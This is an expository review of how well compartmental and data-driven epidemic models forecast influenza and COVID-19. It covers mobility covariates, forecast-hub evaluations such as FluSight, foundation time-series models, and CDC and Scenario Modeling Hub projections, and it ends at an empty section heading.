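The usual way to bring mobility into a compartmental model is to make the transmission rate depend on it:

$$\log \beta(t) = a + b\,x(t)$$

x(t) is a mobility index, such as the change in visits to shops and workplaces relative to normal, and the modeller fits a and b to past cases. The logarithm keeps β positive. Suppose the fit gives a = log 0.4 and b = 1.2. At normal mobility (x = 0), β is 0.4. When visits fall by 30%, x is −0.3 and β is 0.4 × e^(−0.36), or about 0.28. The formula needs two parameters however long the epidemic lasts, whereas a separate β for every week of half a year would need 26.

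But a forecast four weeks ahead needs the mobility index four weeks ahead. People infected this week will mostly enter hospital over the next week or two, so today's mobility helps a little to predict those admissions. Beyond that, the forecaster has to guess future mobility. Suppose the forecaster holds x at −0.3 but mobility returns to normal tomorrow. With γ at 0.2 and almost everyone still susceptible, infections will grow at a rate of 0.2 a day instead of the forecast 0.08. The number infectious will be more than twice the forecast after one week and almost 30 times the forecast after four.

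A forecaster can predict mobility with a second model, which adds that model's errors to the first one's, or assume a course for mobility, which turns the forecast into a projection. *Simulating the effects of mobility restrictions in the spread of SARS-CoV-2* (2022) took the second approach for greater Lisbon and Porto. It simulated four levels of commuting, from unrestricted travel to travel for industrial work only, with transmission varying by day and municipality. A neural network can replace the straight line a + bx and handle many covariates at once, but it still requires their future values or assumptions about them.

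The coefficient b can also drift. A return to normal mobility had a different effect in the summer of 2021, when many people had been vaccinated, than it did a year earlier.

Data-driven models can partly avoid this problem by using a separate formula for each horizon. One formula links today's mobility to cases next week, and another links it to cases in four weeks. These formulas don't need future mobility, because they reflect how cases usually followed mobility in the past. But today's mobility still tends to predict cases less well at longer horizons.

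Some covariates avoid this problem because their future values are known or change slowly. School holidays are scheduled in advance, and a county's age structure changes little in a year. Travel patterns may avoid it too. *Characterizing US Spatial Connectivity and Implications for Geographical Disease Dynamics* (2025) used county mobility networks to reproduce when COVID-19 first reached each American county. The real network did better than a random one, and a fixed network did about as well as one that changed over time. The study did not test the size of later waves, which depends more on how people behave once the virus has arrived.

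### Compartmental models that take in a lot of detail

*Mobility network models of COVID-19 explain inequities and inform reopening* (Chang, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed well-known example. They gave each of 57,000 neighbourhoods in ten large American metropolitan areas its own SEIR compartments. They then used phone data to link the neighbourhoods to 553,000 places, such as restaurants and churches, through 5.4 billion hourly connections. The transmission rate at each place depended on how long people stayed and how crowded it was, which they calculated from visits and floor area.

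Despite all this detail, the model had only three free parameters for each metropolitan area: one scaling transmission at the places people visited, one for transmission within neighbourhoods, and one for the share of people infected at the start. The modellers took the latent and infectious periods and the reporting rate and delay from other studies. They also had to estimate the hourly connections statistically, because the phone data contained only the hourly visits to each place and broader totals of where visitors came from.

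In Chicago, they fitted the model to data from before 15 April 2020 and compared its predictions with cases over the next two and a half weeks. The root-mean-square error was 406 cases a day, hardly worse than the 387 they got by fitting to the whole period. This is strong evidence that mobility explained the course of the first wave. But the model used mobility data recorded during the test weeks, which a forecaster on 14 April would not have had, so the test is weaker evidence that the model can forecast.

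Chang and colleagues used the detail mostly for questions other than the city's total. In their model, a small minority of places accounted for most of the predicted infections, and limiting occupancy worked better than cutting all mobility equally. The model also correctly predicted, from mobility alone, that disadvantaged groups would have higher infection rates. A model with one compartment for all of Chicago could not produce any of these results, even if it forecast the city's total equally well.

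The Global Epidemic and Mobility model, GLEAM, covers the whole world at a coarser scale. *Estimate of Novel Influenza A/H1N1 cases in Mexico* (2009) describes a version with 3,362 subpopulations in 220 countries, each centred on a major transport hub. Their sizes come from a gridded map of world population, and airline traffic and commuting flows from more than 30 countries connect them. With more than 11 million ordered pairs of subpopulations, the model depends on these travel data as the county models do. It requires worldwide data collection and heavy simulation, and it must estimate commuting where no records exist. CDC (2026) still listed a GLEAM-based model among its influenza forecasts that February.

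Data assimilation, best known from weather forecasting, updates a model with new observations as they arrive. One version, the particle filter, runs thousands of copies of an SEIR model with different rates and starting states. When this week's counts come in, the filter gives more weight to the copies whose predictions came close, discards most of the others and continues from there. It can use several signals and places at once if each has an observation model. But the number of copies needed grows very quickly with the number of unknowns, so a filter that works for one city may be impractical for 3,000 linked counties. And although the filter improves the estimates of today's infections and β, it doesn't predict what β will be next month.

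### More places and a longer history

More data can mean more places, more past seasons, or a new kind of signal from the current week. Studies often group these together, but the first two help by giving a model more examples to learn from, and only the third adds information about the present.

Flusion, the best-scoring model in CDC's 2023–24 influenza forecasting exercise, shows how much more training examples can help. In *Flusion*, Ray, Wang and colleagues (2024) had to forecast state hospital admissions, but the reporting system for these had recorded only one ordinary influenza season. They added two older series, the rate of influenza hospitalisation at selected hospitals and the estimated share of outpatient visits due to influenza. They rescaled all three series to be comparable, then trained a gradient-boosting model on all series and places together.

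They used only the added series' values from before the 2023–24 season, so the two new signals and dozens of other places served only as extra examples of how influenza seasons unfold. A forecast for Ohio, for example, did not depend on that week's outpatient visits in Ohio or admissions in Indiana.

After the season, Ray and colleagues removed parts of the training data and repeated the forecasts, using the data available at the time. The scores cover the week of submission and the next three weeks, and the flat baseline scores 1.

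| Model | Places in training | Series in training | Relative WIS | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | All together | All three | 0.625 | 95% |
| Gradient boosting | One at a time | All three | 0.780 | 89% |
| Gradient boosting | All together | Admissions only | 0.857 | 84% |
| Autoregression | All together | Admissions only | 0.815 | 92% |

The longer history reduced the score by 27%, from 0.857 to 0.625, and pooling places reduced it by 20%. Without either kind of extra data, the model's intervals were also too narrow. The plain autoregression beat gradient boosting when both had only the admissions data, as expected when a flexible model has only one season of training data.

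Adjusting the older series mattered less. Ray and colleagues had corrected them for changes in testing and for visits caused by other viruses, but the model did slightly better without these corrections, at 0.600.

These results come from one season in one country, and a model that learns from past winters may do badly in a pandemic. In early February, Flusion also forecast that admissions in New York, Pennsylvania and Michigan would keep falling, when they were about to rise to an unusual second peak.

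### New signals

McDonald and colleagues carefully tested new signals for forecasting COVID-19 cases from June to December 2020. They started with an autoregression for 306 hospital regions that used the current case rate and the rates one and two weeks earlier. They then added each of five indicators separately. Three came from insurance claims, one from the Facebook survey, and one from Google searches about loss of smell or taste. They forecast 7 to 21 days ahead, fitting a separate formula for each horizon.

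Nearly all of the test used the versions of the data available on each forecast date. Training and forecasting with the final, corrected data instead made the scores look up to 10% better and changed the ranking of the indicators.

Most of the indicators helped modestly. The best models beat a flat baseline by about 20% at the shortest horizons and about 10% at the longest, but part of that improvement came from the autoregression without any indicator. The gains from the indicators generally shrank at longer horizons, although the Facebook survey still helped at three weeks. When McDonald and colleagues replaced each indicator with random values from its own history, the gains disappeared, so they did not come merely from adding terms to the formula.

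In this test the indicators helped most when cases were flat or falling, although a signal that leads cases should be most useful just before a surge. When cases were rising, the indicators led them less clearly, and some made forecasts worse. Only the Google search data improved the average forecast during upswings, and the test gave that data an unfair advantage by treating it as available immediately, although Google published it at least a week late in 2020.

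The benefit was also less clear for whole states than for hospital regions. McDonald and colleagues suggest that in small regions with noisy counts, a second measure helps partly by averaging out noise, which matters less in a state with many more cases. If so, new signals should be most useful for the fine-grained forecasts with the noisiest case counts.

Emergency visits have done better in more recent tests. Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University that also took part in the 2021 study, tested emergency visits, Google symptom searches and wastewater as added signals before the 2024–25 season, using data from the previous winter. Emergency visits improved the forecast scores most, according to Shemetov and Weber, even though Delphi simulated a delay of about a week for them and used the latest Google data with no delay as a best case.

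During the 2024–25 season, the autoregression with emergency visits had the best COVID-19 scores of all the models in Delphi's report, including the ensemble of the national COVID-19 forecast hub. It also beat an otherwise identical model without the visits. Its advantage was smaller at longer horizons, as expected from the argument about future covariates. But Delphi calculated these scores for the whole season afterwards, and did not include the model in its submissions until the end of January. The forecasts Delphi submitted scored worse than the hub's ensemble.

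Delphi's influenza models could use emergency-visit data or train on the older series that had helped Flusion, but not both, because the emergency-visit data covered only recent years. Neither choice was clearly better. When scored per head of population, the model with emergency visits did about 10% better than Delphi's submitted forecasts, but it did no better on raw counts, where large states dominate. The submitted forecasts eventually combined both kinds of model.

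More accurate admissions data might have helped more than another signal. When Delphi reran its influenza model with the final, corrected figures instead of the provisional ones, the score improved by about 20%, mostly before and around the peak. Forecasters could not have had those figures in time, so this improvement is an upper limit on the gain from predicting the corrections. Delphi's attempts to correct the provisional figures made influenza forecasts worse. For COVID-19, even the final figures made no significant difference. Delphi also warns that small differences between models may be due to chance, because the standard deviation of scores across weeks and states often exceeded their mean.

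Adding mobility data to forecasts has had mixed results. Vahedi and colleagues forecast county COVID-19 cases on 14 dates from October 2020 to January 2021. They started with a boosted-tree model that used past cases, demographic data and temperature. Adding data on movement within each county, along with recent cases in counties that shared many Facebook friendships with it, reduced the average one-week error from 69.6 to 64.3 cases, or about 8%. Phone-based measures of travel did almost as well.

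Compared with the hub's flat baseline, the Facebook version was 4% worse one week ahead but 19% better four weeks ahead. This doesn't establish that mobility data helps more at longer horizons, because Vahedi and colleagues compared the models with and without mobility only at one week. The model without mobility might also have gained on the baseline by four weeks, since a flat line gets worse quickly when cases are rising or falling.

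Adding new signals can also make forecasts worse when there is too little data to learn their effects. Makkuni and Joshi (2026), in *Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs*, forecast COVID-19 hospitalisations one week ahead in 60 Pennsylvania counties. They fitted a separate autoregression to each county's last eight weeks, then added intensive-care beds, ventilator use and searches for loss of smell or taste. The average error rose from 20.1% to 26.1% in the counties with the most patients, and it also rose in the other counties.

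The added version had five coefficients to estimate from eight weeks of data. McDonald and colleagues pooled all their regions, so they had 6,426 training examples to estimate the seven coefficients in each formula. Data-driven models can therefore have too little data per parameter, just like a compartmental model with too many groups.

Makkuni and Joshi also had a large language model predict next week's values of the three added series, and used those predictions in the autoregression. This reduced the error in the busiest counties to 18.8%, which was still higher than the 17.9% from repeating last week's number.

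## Real-time forecasts up to four weeks ahead

Forecast hubs have compared short-range forecasts for more than a decade, and their influenza records only partly support the common view that data-driven models are more accurate over the next few weeks. Statistical models generally did better until 2020, but neither family has had a consistent lead since then.

### Ten seasons of FluSight

*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the forecasts that teams submitted to CDC over ten influenza seasons. Teams forecast the percentage of clinic visits due to influenza-like illness in the six seasons from 2014–15 to 2019–20, and hospital admissions in the four from 2021–22 to 2024–25. Their methods included statistical, mechanistic, machine-learning and hybrid models.

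Hines and colleagues scored forecasts of hospital admissions with the relative WIS, calculated on logarithms of the counts. They scored forecasts of influenza-like illness by skill, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities a forecaster gave to what happened. Higher skill is better, and 1 is perfect. A forecaster who gave the outcome a probability of 0.8 one week and 0.2 the next has a skill of 0.4.

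They then compared the types with a rank-sum test, which ranks the models by score and calculates how often ranks this uneven would occur by chance if type made no difference. In the influenza-like-illness seasons, statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning models. In the hospital-admission seasons, there was no consistent difference. Ensembles did better overall than single models in both periods.

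McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues (2019) compared 14 models in *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*. They found that the statistical models were significantly better than the others two, three and four weeks ahead, but not one week ahead. The table gives the skill of some of the national forecasts.

| Forecast | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
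|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model G (ten statistical models combined) | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Model D (SIR-type models with humidity data) | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Median of all teams | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Average of past seasons | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Model D had the second-highest skill of all 14 models one week ahead. It was still the best mechanistic model four weeks ahead, but it did worse than the average of past seasons. Only three models, all statistical, did better than that average at four weeks. Within this range, a compartmental model did well at the shortest horizon and lost skill faster than competing statistical models, which is the opposite of the common view. The SIR-type forecasts of Ben-Nun and colleagues had a similar record the following season, beating the historical average only one week ahead.

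This is one mild season, and parts of the comparison are uneven. One mechanistic model joined only in late January, and McGowan and colleagues scored each forecast it had missed as if it had given the outcome almost no probability. Models that used only the official clinic data also outscored those that added weather, Twitter posts or other sources. Five of the six models that the paper's table labels mechanistic used such extra data, compared with half of the statistical ones, so it is hard to say whether the equations or the extra data did the harm. (It also shows that mechanistic modellers were not short of extra data, at least for influenza.)

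Not every comparison from those years favours statistical models. An earlier study of influenza forecasts across all US regions found no substantial difference between the model families, as ContagionLive reported in *Flu Forecasting Models Consistently More Accurate Than Historical Baseline Models*.

The statistical models may have lost their lead after 2020 because they had less relevant data to train on. They had many seasons of clinic visits to learn from, but the hospital series was new, and hospitals did not have to report influenza admissions until February 2022. A shortage of past data should hurt a model that learns from it more than one whose structure comes from equations. Flusion's success in 2023–24, after its developers added older data series, fits this explanation. But the first influenza seasons after the pandemic also came at unusual times of year, and many of the teams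 had changed, so the explanation remains a guess.

### The leading models since 2021

Only six of the 23 models that Mathis and colleagues evaluated beat CDC's baseline in the 2021–22 season, compared with 12 of 18 in 2022–23. These totals include CDC's ensemble and the baseline. The table gives relative WIS across all four horizons for some of the leading models and one that did badly.

| Model | Type | 2021–22 | 2022–23 |
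|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-TimeSeries | Statistical | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| PSI-DICE | Mechanistic | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH | Mechanistic | 1.02 | 0.61 |
| MIGHTE-Nsemble | Ensemble, machine learning and statistical | – | 0.73 |
| FluSight ensemble | Ensemble | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| JHU_IDD-CovidSP | Mechanistic | – | 1.88 |

Delphi's CMU-TimeSeries was the only model to beat the FluSight ensemble in both seasons. MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH, which builds on the worldwide GLEAM simulation, was slightly worse than the baseline in the first season but was the best model in the second.

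The three mechanistic models of 2022–23 came first, third and last. A rank-sum test comparing them with the other 15 models would find no significant difference. If the last one had come seventh, the same test would have shown a significant advantage for mechanistic models at the usual 5% level. With so few models of one type, a single team can decide the result for a season, so finding no consistent difference is weak evidence that the types are equally good.

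The ranking also depends on whether forecasts are scored on raw counts or on their logarithms. JHU_IDD-CovidSP came last on raw counts, where errors in large states dominate, but its relative WIS was 0.82 on the log scale, well below the baseline's and therefore better.

Mathis and colleagues also report coverage for each horizon, which bears on whether compartmental models perform better at longer horizons. In 2022–23, the 95% intervals of CMU-TimeSeries, the leading statistical model, contained the outcome 86% of the time one week ahead and 87% four weeks ahead. Over the same horizons, coverage fell for three mechanistic models, from 88% to 75% for PSI-DICE, from 87% to 74% for JHU_IDD-CovidSP, and from 81% to 78% for MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH. Their intervals therefore became more overconfident further ahead, though coverage alone is a limited measure of accuracy.

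Both families had trouble when admissions changed quickly. Admissions rose steeply in the autumn of 2022, and in the worst week of that November, the FluSight ensemble's one-week-ahead 95% intervals contained the outcome in only 29% of states and territories. Only one model kept its coverage above 80% between October and January. It relied on human judgement and submitted too few forecasts to qualify for the full evaluation.

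CDC scored 28 flu forecasting models for the 2023–24 season. Flusion, a data-driven model, was the only one to beat the FluSight ensemble, and nine did worse than the baseline. Over three seasons, a statistical model, a mechanistic model and a machine-learning model had each come first.

PSI-PROF, from the company that built PSI-DICE, was the best influenza model of 2024–25. Delphi's *season summary 2025* gives it an average WIS of 128.6, against 139.7 for CMU-TimeSeries and 140.8 for the ensemble. Most of the models Delphi compared, both its own and other teams', had errors about twice as large around the peak as before or after it. The season peaked higher and lasted longer than previous ones, and even the better models predicted the downturn too early.

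### COVID-19 deaths and cases

The COVID-19 hub collected forecasts for a disease with no past seasons to learn from. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models of weekly deaths in US states from April 2020 to October 2021. On average, errors were about 76% larger four weeks ahead than one week ahead.

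The flat baseline got worse even faster. Its average WIS rose from 35.8 at one week to 70.1 at four, while the best score at each horizon rose from 24.9 to 39.9. As a result, 11 models beat the baseline one week ahead and 19 beat it four weeks ahead, even though every model had become less accurate. A model's score relative to the baseline can therefore improve with horizon while its forecasts get worse.

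Cramer and colleagues found that the most accurate models included some with mechanistic components and some without. The GLEAM-based model had a relative WIS of 0.77 and CMU-TimeSeries had 0.78. DeepGLEAM, a hybrid that adds a neural network to GLEAM, scored 0.83. Its 95% intervals contained the outcome 91% of the time, compared with 71% for the GLEAM-based model, so the hybrid's intervals were better calibrated even though its overall score was no better.

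Case forecasts were much less successful. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts, and only seven of 22 models beat the baseline for states and territories. Deaths are easier to forecast because reported cases give a few weeks' warning, while no equally clear signal precedes cases.

Lopez and colleagues used estimates of the reproduction number to classify each week in each state as rising, peaking, falling or at a low point. Compared with the baseline's average score, most models did worst in rising weeks and next worst in falling weeks. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, coverage of the 95% intervals dropped below 50%. Teams predicted an increase most often for weeks that turned out to be peaks, so they tended to extend the rise past its end. The baseline always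 predicts a flat line, but it beat most teams in rising and falling weeks because its range was wide enough to include more of the change.

CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. The last set it posted came from the start of the Omicron wave, and reported cases fell outside the ensemble's 95% interval in most places at every horizon, including one week.

Three of the 26 models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated assumed that social distancing or other behaviour would change during the forecast period. Only one of them, CU-select, beat the baseline at both the state and national levels.

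### General-purpose forecasters

Foundation models, a newer kind of data-driven model, are trained on a large collection of time series before being applied to a particular disease. They can then forecast a new series from its recent history without further training, which avoids the shortage of past seasons that limits other neural networks.

One example, Amazon's Chronos-2, has 120 million parameters and was trained on both real and artificial series. It can use one series, such as influenza rates in a neighbouring country, to help forecast another. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, in *Chronos-2* (2026), tested it against the ensemble of RespiCast, the European counterpart of FluSight. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control launched RespiCast in 2023 to collect forecasts one to four weeks ahead (*Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic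 indicators*, 2025). The ensemble combines models ranging from SEIR equations to statistical baselines.

The test used 67 forecast dates from October 2024 to January 2026 and covered influenza-like illness and acute respiratory infection. When Chronos-2 forecast each country separately, it was competitive with the ensemble one week ahead and significantly better at longer horizons. Forecasting the countries together improved its scores further. Its advantage was clearest for acute respiratory infection.

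This is a strong result, because hub ensembles are usually hard to beat. It also runs against the common view that mechanistic models do better at longer horizons, since Chronos-2 has no transmission equations yet improved relative to a partly mechanistic ensemble as the horizon grew. But the test was retrospective. The RespiCast teams had to submit before the outcome was known, while most of the test dates had passed before Ansari and colleagues first described Chronos-2 in late 2025. If the test used corrected counts, that would also have given the model an unfair advantage. Entering Chronos-2 in the hub for a few seasons would show whether it does as well in real time.

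*EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a broader retrospective comparison of 15 data-driven models on 40 datasets covering eight diseases, including COVID-19, dengue and tuberculosis. The forecast horizons depended on how often each dataset was updated.

| Data | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 7 days | 14 days | 30 days |
| Weekly | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Monthly | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |

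Chronos-2 had the best average rank at the short and medium horizons, and TimesFM, another foundation model, had the best at the long one. The two did not differ significantly at any horizon. Simpler methods such as random forests and gradient boosting came close at short horizons but fell behind at longer ones. They sometimes beat the foundation models on small datasets with many zeros, and did better on mosquito-borne diseases, whose outbreaks are more irregular.

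Panja and colleagues included no mechanistic models, so their benchmark cannot show which family is better at long range. The benchmark also scored only single-number forecasts, and the trained models used default settings, which probably favours foundation models because they need little tuning. The naive forecast, which repeats the last observation, was the weakest model overall, although a similar baseline beats many entries in the hubs. This may be partly because 19 of the 40 datasets are daily COVID-19 counts. Reporting often drops at weekends, so repeating Sunday's count is a poor forecast for Monday.

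### Limits of the hub records

Teams choose their own methods, so a difference between model families may be a difference between teams. A group that has worked on compartmental models for 20 years will probably enter one, and will also bring experience in cleaning data and setting sensible ranges. In the early FluSight seasons, about half the forecasts were mechanistic and half statistical, but *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health* notes that the same team had the highest overall skill in four consecutive seasons.

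The best COVID-19 case model, LNQ-ens1, combined three machine-learning models, using weights its developers set by hand each week according to recent performance. They stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave. Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether the model's success came from one of its three components, the data, the developers' weekly judgement or something else. Isolating the effect of the equations would require running two versions of a model on the same data, with only the equations changed.

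The labels are also rough. For 2023–24, CDC assigned them by searching each team's description for keywords and then asked the teams to check the result. "SEIR" or "compartment" made a model mechanistic, and "neural" or "Bayesian" made it machine learning, so an SEIR model fitted with Bayesian methods could count as both. A description that matched neither list counted as statistical. One model labeled "mechanistic" for 2015–16 fitted a parabola to the incidence curve and had no compartments. McGowan and colleagues list six mechanistic models in their table but count five in their text.

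InfluPaint is also hard to classify. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* describes it as a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. It fills in the coming weeks of a season much as an image model fills in the missing part of a picture. But Mathis and colleagues labelled it statistical.

InfluPaint also shows how much a model can change under the same name. In 2022–23 it ranked tenth of 17 on relative WIS, partly because the weeks it generated did not join up properly with the observed ones. Its developers improved the method and the training data, and by 2024–25 it was among the top models. Hines and colleagues found that teams with more years in FluSight tended to have more accurate forecasts, an association that was statistically significant in four seasons. Teams may learn from taking part, or the weaker ones may drop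 out. Either way, a type of model used mostly by newcomers will look worse than it could be.

A longer record would reduce some of these problems, but it would not test the common view's claim about long-range forecasts. Early in a wave, the depletion of susceptible people has little effect, so a four-week forecast mainly tests the estimated growth rate, which an autoregression can also provide. Forecasts made just before a peak do test how well a model accounts for depletion, but they make up a small share of a season's scores.

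The horizons have also become shorter. Teams forecast up to four weeks ahead in 2021–22 and 2022–23, but in 2024–25, according to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*, they forecast one to three weeks ahead. The state forecasts in CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) cover only the current week and the next two.

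## Records of forecasts beyond four weeks

Forecast hubs rarely look more than four weeks ahead, but health agencies and research groups have published many longer forecasts and projections, some of which can now be compared with what happened. Most came from compartmental models, so the results show how well those models do at long range, but not whether a data-driven model would have done better. The direct comparisons between compartmental and data-driven models are retrospective studies of measles and meningococcal disease, and tests of hybrid models, one of which covers 223 days.

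### CDC's COVID-19 scenarios for two winters

In August 2025, CDC published two scenarios for COVID-19 hospital admissions over the winter of 2025–26. CDC's *Scenario Modeling Methods* describes the compartmental model behind them. The model divides the population by age, vaccination and variant, and people become susceptible again after infection but keep some immunity, which wanes. In one scenario, no variant emerges that substantially evades existing immunity. In the other, a moderately evasive variant arrives around 1 November.

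Both scenarios, made more than four months before the peak, had a median peak date of 10 January 2026. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* puts the actual peak in the week ending 3 January, so the projected date was about a week late. Admissions peaked at 2.0 per 100,000 people, less than half of the previous winter's 4.2, and CDC concludes that its scenarios overestimated the height of the peak.

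CDC gives four possible explanations, and more than one may be right. The summer wave was large, peaking at 2.6 admissions per 100,000 in early September, and may have left many people immune. CDC had published the scenarios before that peak, so the model could not account for its full size. No new variant with strong immune escape took hold, but one of the two scenarios had already assumed that none would, so this can explain only part of the error. Infections may also have become less severe, or hospitals may have tested and reported less. In either case, the model could have been right about infections and wrong only about how many would appear in hospital records.

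The accurate date is limited evidence of the model's skill, because repeating the date of the previous winter's peak, the week ending 4 January 2025, would have been right to the week. The model's transmission rate follows a seasonal curve with two peaks a year, which CDC fitted to past data. Crowd forecasters came about as close without a shared model. In October 2025, Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook 2025/26 Monthly Update* (2025) gave the week of 4 January as the most likely week for the season's respiratory peaks. Repeating the previous winter's date does not always work, though. Admissions for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) had also peaked in the week ending 4 January 2025, but the next winter they peaked in late February, about seven weeks later in the season.

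CDC's scenarios for the winter of 2024–25 varied widely with the data used to estimate that summer's admissions. Starting from a sample of hospitals gave a winter peak of 7.2 to 9.7 admissions per 100,000 in late December, while starting from emergency visits gave 4.2 to 5.8 in mid-January. CDC's *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reports that the peak came between those dates, in the week ending 4 January. It reached 5.5 in the national hospital data used to calibrate the model and 4.2 in a separate surveillance network. Both figures fit the lower scenario, but CDC had also built that scenario on the assumption that a highly immune-evasive variant would appear by November, and none did.

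### A year ahead with nine teams

The US Scenario Modeling Hub, which collects projections from several teams under shared assumptions, looked further ahead for the same season. *Scenario Projections of COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025* (Loo, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combined nine teams' projections for April 2024 to April 2025. All six scenarios had the main peak between December and mid-January, with at most a smaller rise in late summer. The larger wave actually came in August and the smaller one in January.

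The likely reason is that the scenarios assumed a fixed pace of viral evolution, with the virus escaping 20% or 50% of existing immunity per year, either at a constant rate or in frequent small steps. According to Loo and colleagues, the variant that spread in the summer of 2024 evaded immunity much better than the one that followed in winter. A constant rate could not produce that pattern, even if its yearly total was right.

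The projections of deaths did better. Their 95% intervals contained close to 95% of the weekly counts in the scenarios that matched actual vaccine policy. But the intervals were wide, and in one of those scenarios projected deaths for the year ranged from 17,000 to 98,000. That range can help a government judge whether COVID-19 will still be a serious problem next year, but it is much less useful for planning how many beds a hospital needs in August.

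### Scoring a projection

*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) evaluates 14 rounds of hub projections from February 2021 to November 2022. The evaluation had to separate errors in the models from errors in the assumptions. In each round, four to nine teams made projections for the next 3 to 12 months, mostly with compartmental models. Rounds usually had four scenarios, which combined two assumptions about one uncertainty, such as vaccine uptake, with two about another, such as how easily a new variant spreads.

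Howerton and colleagues first discarded the weeks after an unanticipated variant exceeded half of infections nationally. From the remaining weeks, they kept the scenario whose assumptions were closest to what happened. For example, two scenarios in the second round capped vaccination at 50% of each priority group. Actual uptake passed that limit, so they kept the other two. When they had no data to judge an assumption, as with compliance with social distancing, they kept both versions. This left 31% of the combinations of scenario and week.

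They then scored the hub's ensemble on these weeks against a flat line from the start of the round, and against the forecast that the COVID-19 forecast hub's ensemble made four weeks before each date. A relative WIS below 1 means that the projections did better than the alternative.

| Outcome | Relative WIS against flat line | Relative WIS against four-week forecasts | Coverage of 95% intervals |
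|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 0.54 | 1.48 | 79% |
| Hospital admissions | 0.61 | 1.41 | 80% |
| Deaths | 0.42 | 2.04 | 78% |

The projections were much better than assuming no change for months, which is a weak standard. They were worse than four-week forecasts, as expected, since a four-week forecast for a date five months into a round could use four more months of data. The individual models were badly overconfident, with 95% intervals that typically contained the outcome only about 40% of the time.

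Choosing the scenarios afterwards gives the projections an advantage that real forecasters don't have. If the models were sound, the scenarios closest to reality should have scored best, but this happened in only 24 of 42 combinations of round and outcome. In the other 18, using a scenario with less realistic assumptions or including the discarded weeks gave a better score, so some good scores probably came from errors that cancelled out.

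New variants also overturned the assumptions in seven of the 14 rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projection, and the hub never released one round because Omicron appeared first. New variants therefore limited how far ahead teams could usefully project COVID-19 during those years, whatever equations they used.

Projections varied in accuracy even when the scenario included the right variant. Those for the 2021 Delta wave assumed about the right transmissibility but missed the wave's timing and size. Howerton and colleagues suggest this was because vaccine protection waned faster than expected and people changed their behaviour when cases fell in early summer. The first Omicron projections were very good over three months. Data from South Africa had already shown how the variant behaved, and so many people were susceptible to it that differences between states mattered less. In a later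 round, some models' results depended heavily on the exact path by which immunity waned, even when its average duration stayed the same.

The last three rounds correctly projected further waves and their rough size, but were less accurate about their timing. CDC's result for 2025–26 was the reverse. A plausible explanation is that the 2022 waves still depended heavily on when new variants arrived, while by 2025 winter peaks had begun to recur around New Year.

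Howerton and colleagues also checked whether the projections got the direction of change right, classifying weeks as rising, flat or falling. The median projection was right 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing and 34% for continuing the current trend. It identified only 24% of rising weeks, the weeks hospitals most need to know about. The four-week forecasts were also right 43% of the time overall, so the longer horizon did not reduce accuracy on this measure, though neither set of forecasts was good.

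### Forecasts of deaths in 2020

An older record, from the first year of the pandemic, covers forecasts up to 12 weeks ahead. Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, screened 386 models and found seven that covered several countries and had published dated forecasts. For forecasts released in October 2020, the median error across models, places and dates rose from 1.0% one week ahead to 26.9% twelve weeks ahead.

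These percentages refer to cumulative deaths, which include deaths that happened before the forecast, so they understate the error in forecasting new deaths. Suppose a country has had 100,000 deaths, a model forecasts 20,000 more, and 60,000 more people die. The forecast total of 120,000 is 25% below the true total of 160,000, but the forecast of new deaths was too low by two-thirds.

Many of the October models missed the winter surge in the northern hemisphere. Friedman and colleagues write that models without a seasonal effect tended to project flat or falling deaths, while those with one projected large increases. Developers had to decide whether to include a seasonal term, since the SEIR equations do not determine this.

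Peak dates were also hard to forecast. The median error was 8 days for forecasts made one week before the peak and 29 days for those made eight weeks before. The forecasts tended to put the peak about a week too early. CDC's scenarios for 2025–26 predicted the peak date far more accurately from more than twice as far ahead, but forecasters in 2020 had no previous COVID-19 winters to learn from.

The study cannot show which family is better, because six of the seven models were mechanistic. The seventh, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, forecast cases from a changing growth rate. Friedman and colleagues belonged to the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), whose model was one of the seven. At 12 weeks, the IHME model had the second-lowest error, 24.6%, after a University of Southern California model at 23.7%. The researchers published their data and code, so others can check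 the comparison.

Friedman and colleagues scored each model on its baseline scenario, its developers' best guess at the future. IHME's projections show how much depended on that guess. In *Modeling COVID-19 scenarios for the United States* (Reiner, Barber and colleagues, 2020), the same SEIR model projected about 382,000 cumulative American deaths by the end of February 2021 if almost everyone wore masks, 511,000 if states reimposed restrictions when deaths rose, and 1,053,000 if they kept lifting them. About 199,000 people had already died, so projected further deaths varied almost fivefold across the three scenarios.

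### Forecasts that run too high

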